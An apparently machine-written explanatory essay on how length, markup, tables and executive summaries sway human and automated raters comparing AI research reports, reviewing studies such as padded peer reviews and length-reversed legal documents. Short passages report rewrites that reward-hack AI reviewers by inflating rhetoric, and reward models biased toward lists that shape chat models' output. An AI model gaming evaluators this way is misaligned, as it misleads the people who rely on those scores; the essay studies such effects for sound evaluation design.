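Other traces are harder to see. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of their style. All three models shifted all 13 features in the same direction, for example towards longer words, a more varied vocabulary and fewer first-person pronouns. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but didn't reverse them. The models also removed some of the words that link causes to effects. Personal stories differ a lot from research reports, but a similar change could do more damage in a report. If the original states that costs rose because the depot needed a new grid connection, a rewrite that mentions both facts without the causal link has lost a finding.

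The choice of rewriting model can also affect the result. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite 120 research papers, with instructions to preserve the science, and then had AI reviewers score them. Giving more emphasis to the existing evidence raised average scores by up to 0.93 points, depending on the rewriter and the reviewer. When the models combined six such changes in one rewrite, papers rewritten by Claude Opus 4.8 gained substantially, while those rewritten by GPT-5.5 hardly gained at all. These rewrites were meant to change the rhetoric, which a normalising rewrite should avoid, and human reviewers might have responded differently. Still, a rewriter that makes one report's evidence sound slightly stronger than the other's could influence a close comparison.

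### Checking that the content survived

The most thorough check starts by listing each claim in the native report with its numbers, qualifications and sources. A checker then marks each claim as kept, changed or missing in the normalised version, and notes anything new. Changes in word order or vocabulary need not count as errors. Human raters in *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026) generally tolerated both, but strongly penalised small changes to facts, shifts in implied intent and unsupported additions.

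Programs can do some of this work. Li and colleagues automatically compared the citations, cross-references, links and image files in each rewritten paper with those in the original. They sent any mismatch back to the model for repair and discarded versions that it couldn't fix. These checks protect a paper's structure but not its sentences, because a model can keep a citation in place while reversing the claim before it.

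A program that compares numbers catches more errors. In the careless rewrite of the bus passage, it would detect that 250 and −10 were missing but not that "may" was, so it should also search for words such as "about", "only", "unless" and "up to". Tables need a comparison cell by cell, including the row and column labels, since a simple count would miss a correct number in the wrong column.

People still have to read a sample, because even a low error rate adds up over a long report. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reports figures for a much easier job, converting test questions from one format to another. Three annotators gave the rewrites an average score of 97.83% for preserving the meaning and 91.67% for preserving the answer. If a model preserved each claim in a report 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, a report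 with 100 claims would contain two errors on average, and only about 13% of such reports would have none. B's report is longer than A's, so it would probably contain more errors.

A sample with no errors is reassuring only if it is large enough. As a rough rule, if a checker finds no errors in a random sample of claims, the true error rate could still be as high as three divided by the sample size (at 95% confidence). That limit is 6% for a sample of 50 claims and 1% for 300. The checker should sample each system's reports separately. If only B uses complicated tables, most of the errors may be in B's reports, and a combined average would hide them.

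Every report should go through the same rewrite, even if it already fits the format. Otherwise the rewritten reports will stand out because they share the rewriting model's style. It also makes sense to choose a rewriting model from a company with no system in the comparison, and to publish how much of each system's text changed. Keeping the original versions lets other researchers repeat the checks.

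### An early example with research ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 language researchers with ideas from an AI system. Both followed the same outline, from a title and problem statement to an experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then edited all the proposals into one style, and the first author read every human proposal to make sure that its content had survived. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

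In the main study, 79 reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible. Without the common style, a critic could have attributed either result to the writing. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found that when the style of a research idea changed, automatic judges' scores changed most for clarity and second most for feasibility, even though feasibility may seem independent of style.

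The editing instructions nevertheless allowed some changes to content. The editing model had to preserve the exact meaning of each idea and not rename any AI models, but it also had to replace any version of Claude or Llama with the latest one, presumably because an outdated name could have identified the AI's ideas. This turned plans to test an old model into plans to test a new one. The editing model also had to delete citations that were only numbers and keep those with authors' names, so reviewers saw a proposal's citations only if its writer had cited by name.

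### SciArena

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies some of these techniques on a public voting site for questions about scientific literature. For each question a researcher enters, the site finds 30 relevant passages and gives the same passages to two randomly chosen models. According to the paper, the site asks the models for plain text without Markdown. A second model, at first GPT-4o and later GPT-4.1, removes any remaining Markdown, numbers the citations and moves them to the end of a sentence or clause. It is instructed to make only the changes this requires. A program then matches the citations to the reference list, and the researcher votes for one answer, a tie or "both bad". The generation prompt printed in the paper contains no request for plain text, so the second model may have done most of the standardising.

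Some differences survived the standardization. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's o3 model lists four challenges as (i) to (iv) inside a paragraph. The list remains even though the Markdown was removed, and Zhao and colleagues name clear structure as one of o3's strengths. Converting the citations also introduced errors. An answer about poultry feed cites Moss and colleagues under seven labels, from 2021a to 2021g, but its reference list contains only one paper by them. It also cites "Unknown et al. 2024a". A voter who judged the research by the number of different labels would have overestimated it.

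The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the 20,832 votes the site collected, with extra terms for length and citations, and reported the coefficients below. The last column converts each coefficient into the chance of winning for an answer that is one unit higher on that feature than its opponent, when the two answers are the same on the other features and come from equally strong models.

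| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.141 | 53.5% |
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 51.0% |
| Citations that support the text | 0.155 | 53.9% |
| Irrelevant or contradicting citations | −0.154 | 46.2% |

The size of a unit depends on how the analyst scales the feature, so the percentages are only a guide. The last two rows also depend on another language model, o4-mini, which decided whether each citation supported the text. Even so, voters seem to have cared more about whether citations were relevant than about how many there were. They may have checked the sources, or the answers with relevant citations may have been better in other ways. The votes are public, so other researchers can re-analyse them.

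Zhao and colleagues compare SciArena's length coefficient with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena, 0.27 on Vision Arena, where people ask about images, and 0.33 on Search Arena, where the models search the web. They conclude that SciArena has less length bias and produces more reliable votes. Uniform formatting could have contributed to the lower coefficient. On a site that keeps the original layout, longer answers may also have more headings and bold text, and if an analysis doesn't separate these from length, the length coefficient could include part of their effect.

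But the sites differ in much more than formatting. SciArena's first voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training, while Chatbot Arena is open to anyone. On SciArena, both models work from the same 30 passages, so a longer answer may have less to add than on a site where each model does its own search. The sites also use different models and questions, and the analysts may have scaled length differently. A fair test would show some SciArena voters the original formatting and others the cleaned-up version, on the same questions.

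More direct evidence that the votes are reliable comes from a check of 400 comparisons from the first phase, in which a second expert agreed with the original voter 82% of the time on average. When voters repeated their own comparisons at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time. Both figures measure consistency, and voters who always preferred the longer answer would also be consistent.

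### When layout is part of the product

Tables and headings are part of the product, and Hwang and colleagues suspected that reformatting had hurt Elicit's reports in their study.

*How we evaluated Elicit Reports*, an undated article by Elicit, describes what readers valued in the original layout. The company paid 17 researchers with doctorates to compare its reports with those of five other tools, using questions from their own fields. They rated Elicit's reports 7.3 out of 10 on average for overall quality, compared with 6.8 for Undermind, 6.1 for ChatGPT's deep-research tool and 3.9 for Gemini's. One researcher called a 40-row table comparing studies "a huge piece of work". Others liked the clear methods section and the citations that opened the exact passage supporting a claim. Converting the reports to plain text with numbered references would have removed most of what they praised.

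Accuracy scores were much closer. The researchers picked and checked the five most important claims in each report, giving half a point for a minor error. Elicit averaged 4.3 out of 5, and ChatGPT and Ai2 Scholar QA both averaged 4.2. The accuracy of the main claims therefore explains little of Elicit's lead over ChatGPT in overall quality. Elicit's tables and navigation may explain some of it, as may its choice of sources, since several researchers complained that other tools cited news articles or general websites.

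Elicit may also have benefited because the researchers apparently knew which tool wrote each report, since the company asked them to generate the competing reports themselves. Elicit acknowledges that paying the researchers, and using the same people for several rounds as its reports improved, could have biased the results. The competing tools were also early versions, including one built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers' comments are useful evidence of what readers value in a layout, but we can't tell from the scores how much the layout affected them.

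Researchers can keep the layout and ask about it separately. For *Wyvern* (2026), a system that writes illustrated reports, 27 volunteers from computing research compared unnamed reports in random order. They judged structure, presentation, and the informativeness of figures and tables, as well as relevance and coverage. Wu and colleagues' automatic judge similarly compares the organisation of the original reports without holding them to a preferred template. Answers to separate questions may still influence each other, because a rater who likes a table may also score the report higher for coverage. Showing some raters the original reports and others normalised versions would measure the effect of layout more directly.

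## What length does to human preferences

Even when both reports use the same layout, System B's is still 4,000 words long and System A's 1,500, and people often vote for the longer text. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study and the voters in SciArena both tended to prefer longer text, but in voting records like these, the longer text may also be the better one.

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians made 26,804 blinded choices between answers to medical questions, and the winning answers tended to be longer. For 5,168 of the comparisons, the clinicians had also scored both answers on several criteria. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted their choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 versus 0.551, on a scale where 0 means no help in predicting the vote).

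The paper calls the first group surface features. But clarity and completeness are the clinicians' own ratings, and a complete answer has a real advantage over an incomplete one. The two groups also overlap, since all the features together reached only 0.731, so these figures can't isolate the contribution of length. Length was a poor guide to accuracy in this collection. About half of the accuracy ratings for the longer answers were failing, compared with a quarter for the shorter answers. Hard cases may explain some of that, because they need longer answers and are easier to get wrong.

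To learn more, researchers have to change the length of a text themselves and see what happens to the votes.

### Making the weaker document longer

Yang and colleagues did this with their legal documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each one at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The tasks included drafting questions for a client interview and comparing ways to finance a deal. For the higher levels, the researchers asked for deeper analysis, fuller coverage and more attention to competing interpretations, all of which require more words. The excellent version was typically 1.4 times as long as the good one and twice as long as the intermediate one.

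As a result, the version meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the 1,530 comparisons, so someone who always picked the longer document would have had a nearly perfect score. The lawyers picked the version meant to be better only 66.9% of the time, so they weren't simply following that rule. But we can't tell from the original votes whether they recognised better work or leaned towards longer work. The version meant to be better was shorter in only about 11 comparisons, which is far too few for a reliable statistical adjustment.

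The researchers therefore invited lawyers back to judge some of their pairs again, with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent document and had the same model write the weaker one again, with the same instructions on quality plus a target length:

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

Here $w_E$ is the number of words in the excellent document and $w_B$ the number in the original weaker one. If the excellent document has 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target is 3,000. The gap is still 1,000 words, but the weaker document is now the longer one. The researchers adjusted the requested length until they got a complete version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent document. Each lawyer then saw the excellent document and the new weaker one in random order.

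Twelve lawyers made 300 of these comparisons. The table shows how often they preferred the excellent version before and after the change.

| Excellent version compared with | Comparisons | Win rate before | Win rate after | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| Either | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

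The excellent version's wins fell from 211 to 131, so the lawyers now chose the version meant to be worse slightly more often. The intervals are wide, mostly because there were only twelve lawyers, but even the smallest drop in the overall interval is 11 points.

### How much of the preference goes with length

Yang and colleagues use a simple model to divide the original preference into two parts. $L$ is the part that goes with being longer, and $Q$ is everything else, including quality. Before the change, both parts favour the excellent version. Afterwards, length counts against it:

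$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves $2L$, so $L$ is half of the 26.7-point drop, or 13.3 points. The two win rates average 57.0%, so $Q$ is 7.0 points. $L$ is about 66% of the excellent version's original 20.3-point advantage over an even split. Under this model, the excellent version would win 57% of the time if the two documents were equally long.

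The 66% is a rough estimate. The 95% interval for $L$ runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points, and the share of the advantage that goes with length could be from about 44% to 94%. The researchers calculated these intervals by resampling the lawyers, without accounting for how some legal tasks may produce unusual votes.

The model also assumes that the new version differs from the old one only in length, but an AI that has to fill 3,000 words instead of 1,000 may add useful analysis or repeat itself. If the new material was useful enough to lower the excellent version's win rate by 10 points, apart from any effect of length, then length would account for only 8.3 points of the original advantage and everything else for 12.0. If the extra text was padding that made the weaker document 10 points less attractive, length would account for 18.3 points and everything else for 2.0. The votes fit all of these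 explanations equally well. Having other lawyers list the points in the old and new documents, without voting on them, would help show which explanation is right.

Another weakness of the model is that it treats 1,000 extra words as equally persuasive whichever document has them. But 2,000 words is twice as long as 1,000, while 3,000 is only one and a half times 2,000. Readers who respond to the ratio would see a smaller difference after the change than before it, and the model would underestimate the effect of length. If the effect grew with the logarithm of the ratio, length would account for about 20 points of the excellent version's 24.4-point lead over an even split against an intermediate version half as long, compared with 15.8 points under this model.

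Against this, the original comparisons contain no sign that the size of the gap matters. Yang and colleagues divided them into four groups by the difference in word count:

| Difference in length | Better version preferred |
|---|---|
| 3 to 337 words | 64.0% |
| 337 to 595 words | 67.1% |
| 596 to 961 words | 70.7% |
| 962 to 3,171 words | 65.7% |

The researchers suggest that lawyers may notice which document is longer but pay little attention to how much longer it is. That would make the symmetric model more reasonable. The pattern is still odd. The biggest gaps in length should mostly come from pairs of excellent and intermediate work, which also differ most in quality, so even lawyers who ignored length should have done better on those pairs. Perhaps very long documents also put readers off, which would cancel some of their advantage.

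The returning lawyers had already seen the excellent document, and some might have changed their votes on a second look even if the researchers had not edited the other document. Yang and colleagues describe no group that judged the same unchanged pairs twice, so the size of this effect is unknown. It would have to be very large to explain the 27-point drop.

### Adding words but no content

A cleaner test of length adds words that are known to be useless. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They asked researchers to judge the quality of written reviews that other researchers had received on papers submitted to the conference.

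Goldberg and colleagues chose ten reviews and lengthened each by hand. They turned the headings on the review form into opening sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions and copied in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. They then randomly gave each of 458 researchers either the original or the long version of one review, along with the paper it reviewed. None of the researchers had seen the original reviews beforehand or been told that the experiment was about length.

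The long versions scored 4.29 out of 7 on average and the originals 3.73. If we pick one score for each version of a review at random, the long version has the higher score 64% of the time, counting ties as half (the 95% interval is 60% to 69%). Experience made little difference, as the figure was 65% for people who had reviewed for the conference and 61% for those who had supervised reviewers.

Nobody in the experiment compared two versions, so the 64% is not a win rate. A rater who saw both reviews side by side might notice that one repeats the other with extra filler, and vote against it. Two AI reports on buses would not share their wording like that, so padding would be harder to spot than in these reviews, though probably easier than in a text read on its own.

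The evaluators also rated four qualities on a five-point scale. Padding raised the score for coverage by 0.83 points, but raised those for understanding, supporting evidence and constructive feedback by only 0.25 to 0.37. So the useless text mainly made reviews look more complete. Some of it may also have made them slightly more complete by the criterion evaluators were given, which was whether the review covered "all the required aspects". A review that spells out its verdict on soundness and presentation mentions more aspects in its text, even if the form already contained those verdicts.

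Longer reviews may really be better on average when nobody has tampered with them. *On the peer review reports* (2023) found preliminary evidence that journal articles with longer reviews later receive more citations. Its sample was not random, and citations are a crude measure of quality. If the link is real, an editor who uses length as a rule of thumb will often be right, but Goldberg and colleagues' experiment shows how easily someone could exploit that rule.

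The rule may be less useful for AI reports. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues) tested 17 research systems and found that longer reports were common but not consistently better. Deep-research tools from Google and OpenAI wrote longer reports than an open-source competitor but did not consistently beat it on depth of analysis. Automatic judges scored the reports, so this is indirect evidence about human readers, although the judges agreed with people about depth 92.5% of the time in a separate check.

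### When the shorter text does better

Education researchers have studied this problem for much longer, because teachers and examiners have always had to mark essays of different lengths. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) report two studies that seem to contradict each other.

In the first study, trained raters scored 2,389 English essays by upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes and wrote about 311 words on average. Their general English ability and background factors such as gender and country explained 38% of the variation in scores. Adding word count raised this to 62%. The raters may have been rewarding length for its own sake, but the longer essays may also have been better argued. The measure of ability came from school grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' opinions of their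 own writing. A student can be good at arguing a case in writing without standing out on any of these, and would probably write more as well.

In the second study, 84 trainee teachers marked essays from the same collection. The researchers picked short, medium and long essays with matching scores from the trained raters. This time the short essays scored highest, averaging 3.11 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 2.78 for medium essays and 2.70 for long ones. Most of the difference came from weak essays. Among those the trained raters had scored 2, the short ones averaged 2.33 and the long ones 1.49.

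The trainees may have disliked length. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that language teachers associate longer texts with more mistakes. But the way the researchers matched the essays could also produce this result. If trained raters give credit for length, a long essay needs more faults than a short one to get the same low score. A trainee who ignored length would notice the extra faults and mark the long essay down. The experiment would then be more evidence that the trained raters favoured length. Fleckenstein and colleagues discuss this possibility, but think it more likely that length is partly a fair sign of quality in a timed test and that the trainees gave it too little weight.

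They also point out that the right length depends on the type of text. Writing a lot shows a student's fluency in a 30-minute exam, but it may just annoy the reader of an email. An AI report could be closer to either, depending on who asked for it. A researcher who wants every study on hydrogen buses may welcome 4,000 words, while a councillor with a meeting in ten minutes won't.

Expertise doesn't seem to stop length from influencing ratings. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which experienced raters' scores followed essay length slightly more closely than novices' scores did. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study had a median of ten years' experience, and Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators judged the kind of work they did themselves.

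### Making the longer answer shorter

A researcher can also shorten the winning text and see whether it still wins. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes a system that finds scientific papers and uses them to answer questions. Scientists compared its answers with those written by other scientists. When the system used GPT-4o to write its answers, it won 70.0% of the comparisons and tied 6.8%, but its answers were 2.4 times as long as the human ones.

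To check whether length was the reason, the researchers asked GPT-4o to summarise the system's answers to 50 randomly chosen questions in fewer than 300 words. The summaries averaged about 333 words, close to the length of the human answers. Scientists preferred the summaries or called a tie in 75% of cases, almost the same as the 76.8% for the full answers. The researchers conclude that the system did not win merely because it wrote more.

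That seems right, but the comparison is less exact than the two percentages make it look. Both combine wins and ties. If shortening an answer had turned many of its wins into ties, 75% could mean 45% wins and 30% ties, a much weaker result than before. With only 50 questions, the margin of error is also about 12 points either way. And a summary of a long answer differs somewhat from what the system would have written under a 300-word limit, because the system had already done the research for the longer version and could keep the best of it.

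Length seemed to matter little here and a lot to the lawyers, possibly because of how much the texts differed in quality. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose levels of quality that were hard to tell apart, and all their documents came from the same model. *OpenScholar*'s answers had a larger lead to begin with, and length probably has less influence when one text is clearly better. The experiments also changed length in different ways. Bringing two answers to the same length removes an advantage, whereas Yang and colleagues gave that advantage to the other text.

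The scientists' comments suggest they wanted the extra content. In a sample of 59 written explanations, they mentioned coverage as a reason for their choice in 29%, more often than relevance (23%), organisation (12%) or citations (9%). After the answers were shortened, scientists often said that both the summaries and the human answers needed more detail.

### Why readers might prefer the longer report

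The simplest explanation is that longer reports contain more of what readers want, such as B's extra cities. The comments on *OpenScholar* fit this, but the padded reviews don't, because they scored higher without any new content.

Readers may also take length as a sign of effort. Writing 4,000 words takes a person several hours, so a long report from a consultant at least shows that someone spent time on it. A language model can produce the same number of words in minutes, and much of it may be filler. Readers who have spent years judging reports by people could easily apply the same assumption to a model's report. This is plausible, but none of the experiments above tests it separately.

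There is better evidence that readers prefer longer reports because they look more complete. A report with sections on cost, range, depots, noise and driver training seems to cover the subject, even if the last three sections contain only general remarks. Coverage scores rose sharply for padded reviews, as we would expect if readers judge completeness partly by the amount of text.

Readers may not have time to check a long report properly. Suppose report A cites 20 sources and report B cites 60, and one in ten citations is wrong in each. A reader who spends two minutes per citation can check five in ten minutes and will find, on average, half an error in either report, although A contains two and B contains six. The two reports will look equally reliable, and B will look more thorough.

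The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study spent a median of 1.92 minutes on each comparison, which is enough to read about 480 words at an ordinary pace. In half of the pairs, the difference in length alone was roughly 600 words or more. The lawyers judged three pairs made from the same three documents, so they had already read some of the text by the second and third comparisons, but many of them must still have skimmed.

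These explanations call for different remedies, so it would help to know which matter most. *Judging the Judges* (2026) offers a starting point, though it tested only automatic judges. It used 50 pairs in which one answer was a longer version of the other with no new facts, and other pairs in which one answer was complete and the other cut short. A judge that responds only to length should choose the longer text in both sets, while one that responds to quality should choose the complete answer but not favour the wordier version. Three of the five models favoured the wordier version. Claude slightly favoured the shorter version and still chose the complete answer over the cut one 96% of the time.

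An experiment with people could use the same idea and go a little further. A researcher could prepare four versions of a report on buses:

- **Short:** 1,500 words.
- **Repeated:** 3,000 words, with the same findings explained twice.
- **Broad:** 3,000 words, with new sections on noise, depots and driver training that contain no new evidence.
- **Extended:** 3,000 words, with maintenance records from four more cities.

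Different groups of raters would then each compare two of them:

| Comparison | What differs | What a preference for the first version would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Extended and Repeated | Findings, at equal length | Readers value the extra content |
| Broad and Repeated | Topics mentioned, at equal length | Readers reward apparent completeness |
| Repeated and Short, with three minutes to decide | Length, under time pressure | Readers favour length when they can't read everything |
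| Repeated and Short, with unlimited time | Length, without time pressure | Readers favour length even after reading |

If *Repeated* beats *Short* by much more under time pressure, raters are probably using length as a shortcut, and giving them more time should help. To test for apparent effort, the researcher could tell half the raters in the last group that both reports took the same amount of work to produce. A smaller preference for *Repeated* in that half would mean the others had been giving credit for effort. If the preference stayed the same, some readers might find a report easier to understand when it explains things twice, which would be hard to call a bias.

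## What tables, headings and executive summaries do

A reader who can't finish two long reports has to choose which parts to read, and layout influences that choice. A heading shows where the winter range figures are, a table puts two prices side by side, and an opening summary may be the only part that everyone reads. Tidy pages can also make a report look carefully prepared. Any of these effects could change which report the reader votes for, even if both contain the same findings.

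### How much of two reports a rater can read

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most people read between 175 and 300. Two reports of 3,000 words each would therefore take just over 25 minutes to read at the average speed, 20 minutes for a fast reader and 34 for a slow one.

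The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study spent a median of 1.92 minutes on a comparison, which is enough time to read only about 8% of two 3,000-word reports. They had already seen some of the text in other pairs, but reading three reports of that length once each would still take 38 minutes, or almost 13 minutes for each of the three possible comparisons.

Skimming the two reports would still take 13 minutes at 450 words a minute, an older estimate that Brysbaert cites. He also finds no evidence that people have several reading speeds to switch between, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it for something. A rater who votes on two long reports after two minutes has therefore mostly scanned them, and headings, bold phrases and tables are the easiest things to spot.

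Votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous chatbots, fit this explanation. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) compared votes cast after one question with votes cast after a longer conversation. After one question, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its opponent had 15.8% higher odds of winning. In longer conversations, the increase was only 3.1%. Varied vocabulary, which people notice only by reading, mattered about equally in both (16.2% and 13.7%). However, users decided whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

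### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, studied six features besides length: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". To measure human preferences, they took 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena and counted how often each feature appeared in the preferred and rejected answers.

The researchers also ran a controlled test, but only with automatic judges. They collected answers that contained a feature, removed it, and asked the judges to choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. The judges were GPT-4 Turbo and six smaller models built to predict preferences. A tie counted as half a win.

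| Feature | Share of answers people preferred | Share of answers people rejected | Win rate with the feature, GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate with the feature, six other judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 89.5% | 37.5% to 99.3% |
| List | 38.8% | 31.7% | 75.8% | 50.0% to 93.5% |
| Emoji | 0.73% | 0.62% | 86.8% | 15.0% to 97.3% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 80.5% | 28.5% to 77.8% |
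| Link | 1.20% | 1.08% | 87.3% | 27.0% to 84.8% |
| Affirmative opening | 7.3% | 6.5% | 88.8% | 21.0% to 85.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the feature in every row, while the other judges disagreed widely, especially about emojis. These win rates can't replace human ones. The human columns don't show that people preferred answers because of bold text or lists, since the preferred answers were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160.

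Zhang and colleagues conclude that people like bold text, lists and exclamation marks but don't share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links. The second half of that conclusion is weakly supported, because emojis were about 18% more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, similar to the 17% for exclamation marks. The difference for emojis looks tiny because hardly any answers had one.

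It is also odd to call links formatting, because removing a link, unlike removing bold type, makes the answer harder to check.

A language model may use lists or tables because its training rewarded them, although a neat layout, like length, can look like a sign of effort. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to score answers, and it preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. After they added examples that always favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the training data, that rose to 77.5%. Chat models trained on scores with this kind of bias then used more lists and bold text.

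Layout can differ even between versions of one model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a preview version that used more tables and headings than the stable version, which tended to use continuous prose. A rater who takes headings as a sign of careful work may be responding to this kind of difference in layout.

### Length and markup in the same votes

It is hard to say how much any one of these features matters because they tend to appear together, as they do in MultiPref, a public collection of human votes on AI answers. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed 30,847 MultiPref judgements, made by 227 annotators, after removing ties. Two crowd workers and two experts had judged each pair of answers.

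In 58.7% of the judgements, one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The longer answer won 73% of these, or 0.99 in log-odds, the scale that the Bradley-Terry model uses. In 26.4% of the judgements, only one answer contained Markdown, such as headings, lists or bold type. That answer also won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.98).

The length estimate hardly changed with the size of the difference in length. It was 0.91 when the researchers counted an answer as longer if it had at least 1.25 times as many words as the other, and 1.05 when they required three times as many. The lawyers' votes showed a similar pattern.

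It would be a mistake to conclude that length and markup each add 0.98 or so. Ferrara and colleagues estimated them separately, and the longer answer is often the one with markup. Suppose the two always went together. The answer that was longer and formatted would win 73% of the time whether readers cared about length, markup or both. Only pairs in which a long plain answer meets a short formatted one could tell these explanations apart:

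| What readers respond to | Longer answer wins when it has the markup | Longer answer wins when the shorter one has the markup |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 73% | 73% |
| Markup only | 73% | 27% |
| Both equally | 73% | 50% |

The published shares show that the presence of markup alone cannot explain why the longer answer wins 73% of the time overall. Even if every pair that differed in markup also differed in length, at least 32.3% of all judgements would compare answers that clearly differed in length but not in the presence of markup. If only the presence of markup mattered, the longer answer would win half of those, and would have to win more than 100% of the remaining cases to reach 73%.

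Every formatted answer could have been the longer one in its pair, so length, or something that comes with it, could still account for the whole markup figure. The markup measure also treats an answer with one bold word the same as an answer with ten headings, so the amount of markup may matter even when both answers in a pair have some.

In Compar:IA's data, much of the apparent advantage of headings came from other features that tend to appear with them. When Zilinskas and colleagues looked at headings alone, an answer with one standard deviation more headings than its opponent had 22.3% higher odds of winning. That fell to 9.1% once they accounted for bold text, lists, emojis and code blocks, and to 6.8% in a slightly smaller set of votes once they also accounted for length and language. Between otherwise equal answers, the drop from 22.3% to 6.8% means the answer with more headings has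 just under a 52% chance of winning, rather than 55%.

Even perfectly separating length from markup wouldn't show whether markup makes answers better or all the annotators are biased towards it. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes alone can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose one annotator's votes favour markup by 1.5 on the log-odds scale and another's by 0.5. The votes show that the first annotator likes markup more, but they are equally consistent with markup being worth nothing, which would mean both annotators are biased, and with its being worth 0.5, which would mean only the first is.

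### When experts take an hour

If layout mattered only to raters in a hurry, it should matter much less to those who take their time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from slower raters. In this OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, such as preparing a slide deck, spreadsheet or legal document, experts from 44 occupations compared unlabelled AI work with work by a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

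The experts explained their choices, and the researchers automatically sorted the explanations by main reason. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting lost mainly because of formatting errors, and Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they didn't follow instructions. Claude did best overall, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with the human work. It was particularly good at document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 at accuracy.

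So formatting still mattered after an hour, but many of the formatting problems were real defects. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. A client could reasonably reject a slide with text running off the edge, even if the analysis was sound.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 a prompt telling it to turn its files into images and check the layout. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and the model's win rate against the human work rose by five percentage points. The prompt also told GPT-5 to check that its work was correct and avoid wordiness, so better formatting may explain only part of the gain.

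The sorting method is also limited because it gave each explanation a single label, so an expert who disliked both the layout and the analysis would count towards only one of them. The results cover a mixture of file types. GPT-5 did better on plain text, and Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, which suggests that layout might decide fewer comparisons between ordinary written reports.

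### Tables

A table is most useful when a reader has to compare several options on several points. For example, a report that compares five types of bus on four criteria has 20 figures. If those figures are in prose, a reader comparing the winter range of two buses has to find two sentences, possibly a page apart, and check that both use the same temperature. A table puts both ranges in the same column.

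A table can also make a report look worse. If nobody has published the winter range of one bus, the table has an empty cell, whereas prose can pass over the gap. An entry like "up to 30%, below −10 °C" doesn't fit well in a narrow column, so its qualifications are easy to lose, and the table may look more certain than the evidence behind it.

The studies above don't isolate these effects. Zhang and colleagues didn't test tables, and Zilinskas and colleagues didn't count how many tables each report had. GDPval's experts judged whole files. The Elicit users who praised a 40-row table were praising its contents as well as its layout.

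A direct test would use three versions of one AI report with identical findings. The first would give the report's 20 numbers in sentences, the second in a table, and the third in both. A different group of raters would compare each version with a report from another system, which would be the same for every group. Because each rater would see only one version, they would be less likely to notice the manipulation than if they saw two versions together.

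Suppose the report wins 50% of its comparisons with the figures in prose, 58% with the table and 59% with both. The table would add about eight percentage points, and repeating the figures in prose would add almost nothing. If the version with both won 66%, raters might be rewarding the extra length, or some might find the explanation of the figures useful. The researcher should also ask each group to find a particular figure and record how long it takes. If the table wins more votes but doesn't help anyone find or compare figures, raters are probably responding to its appearance.

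### Executive summaries

An executive summary affects which part of the report a rater judges. At 238 words a minute, a 150-word summary takes 38 seconds to read. If both reports have one, a rater who spends 1.92 minutes on the comparison has about 40 seconds left after reading both summaries. The rater is then mostly comparing summaries, which gives an advantage to a system that does weak research but summarises well.

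If only report B has a summary, the rater learns B's recommendation in 38 seconds but has to search for A's, which may be on the last page. The rater may conclude that A has no clear answer. A reader in a hurry would have a fair reason to prefer B, but the missing summary matters much less to someone who plans to read the whole report.

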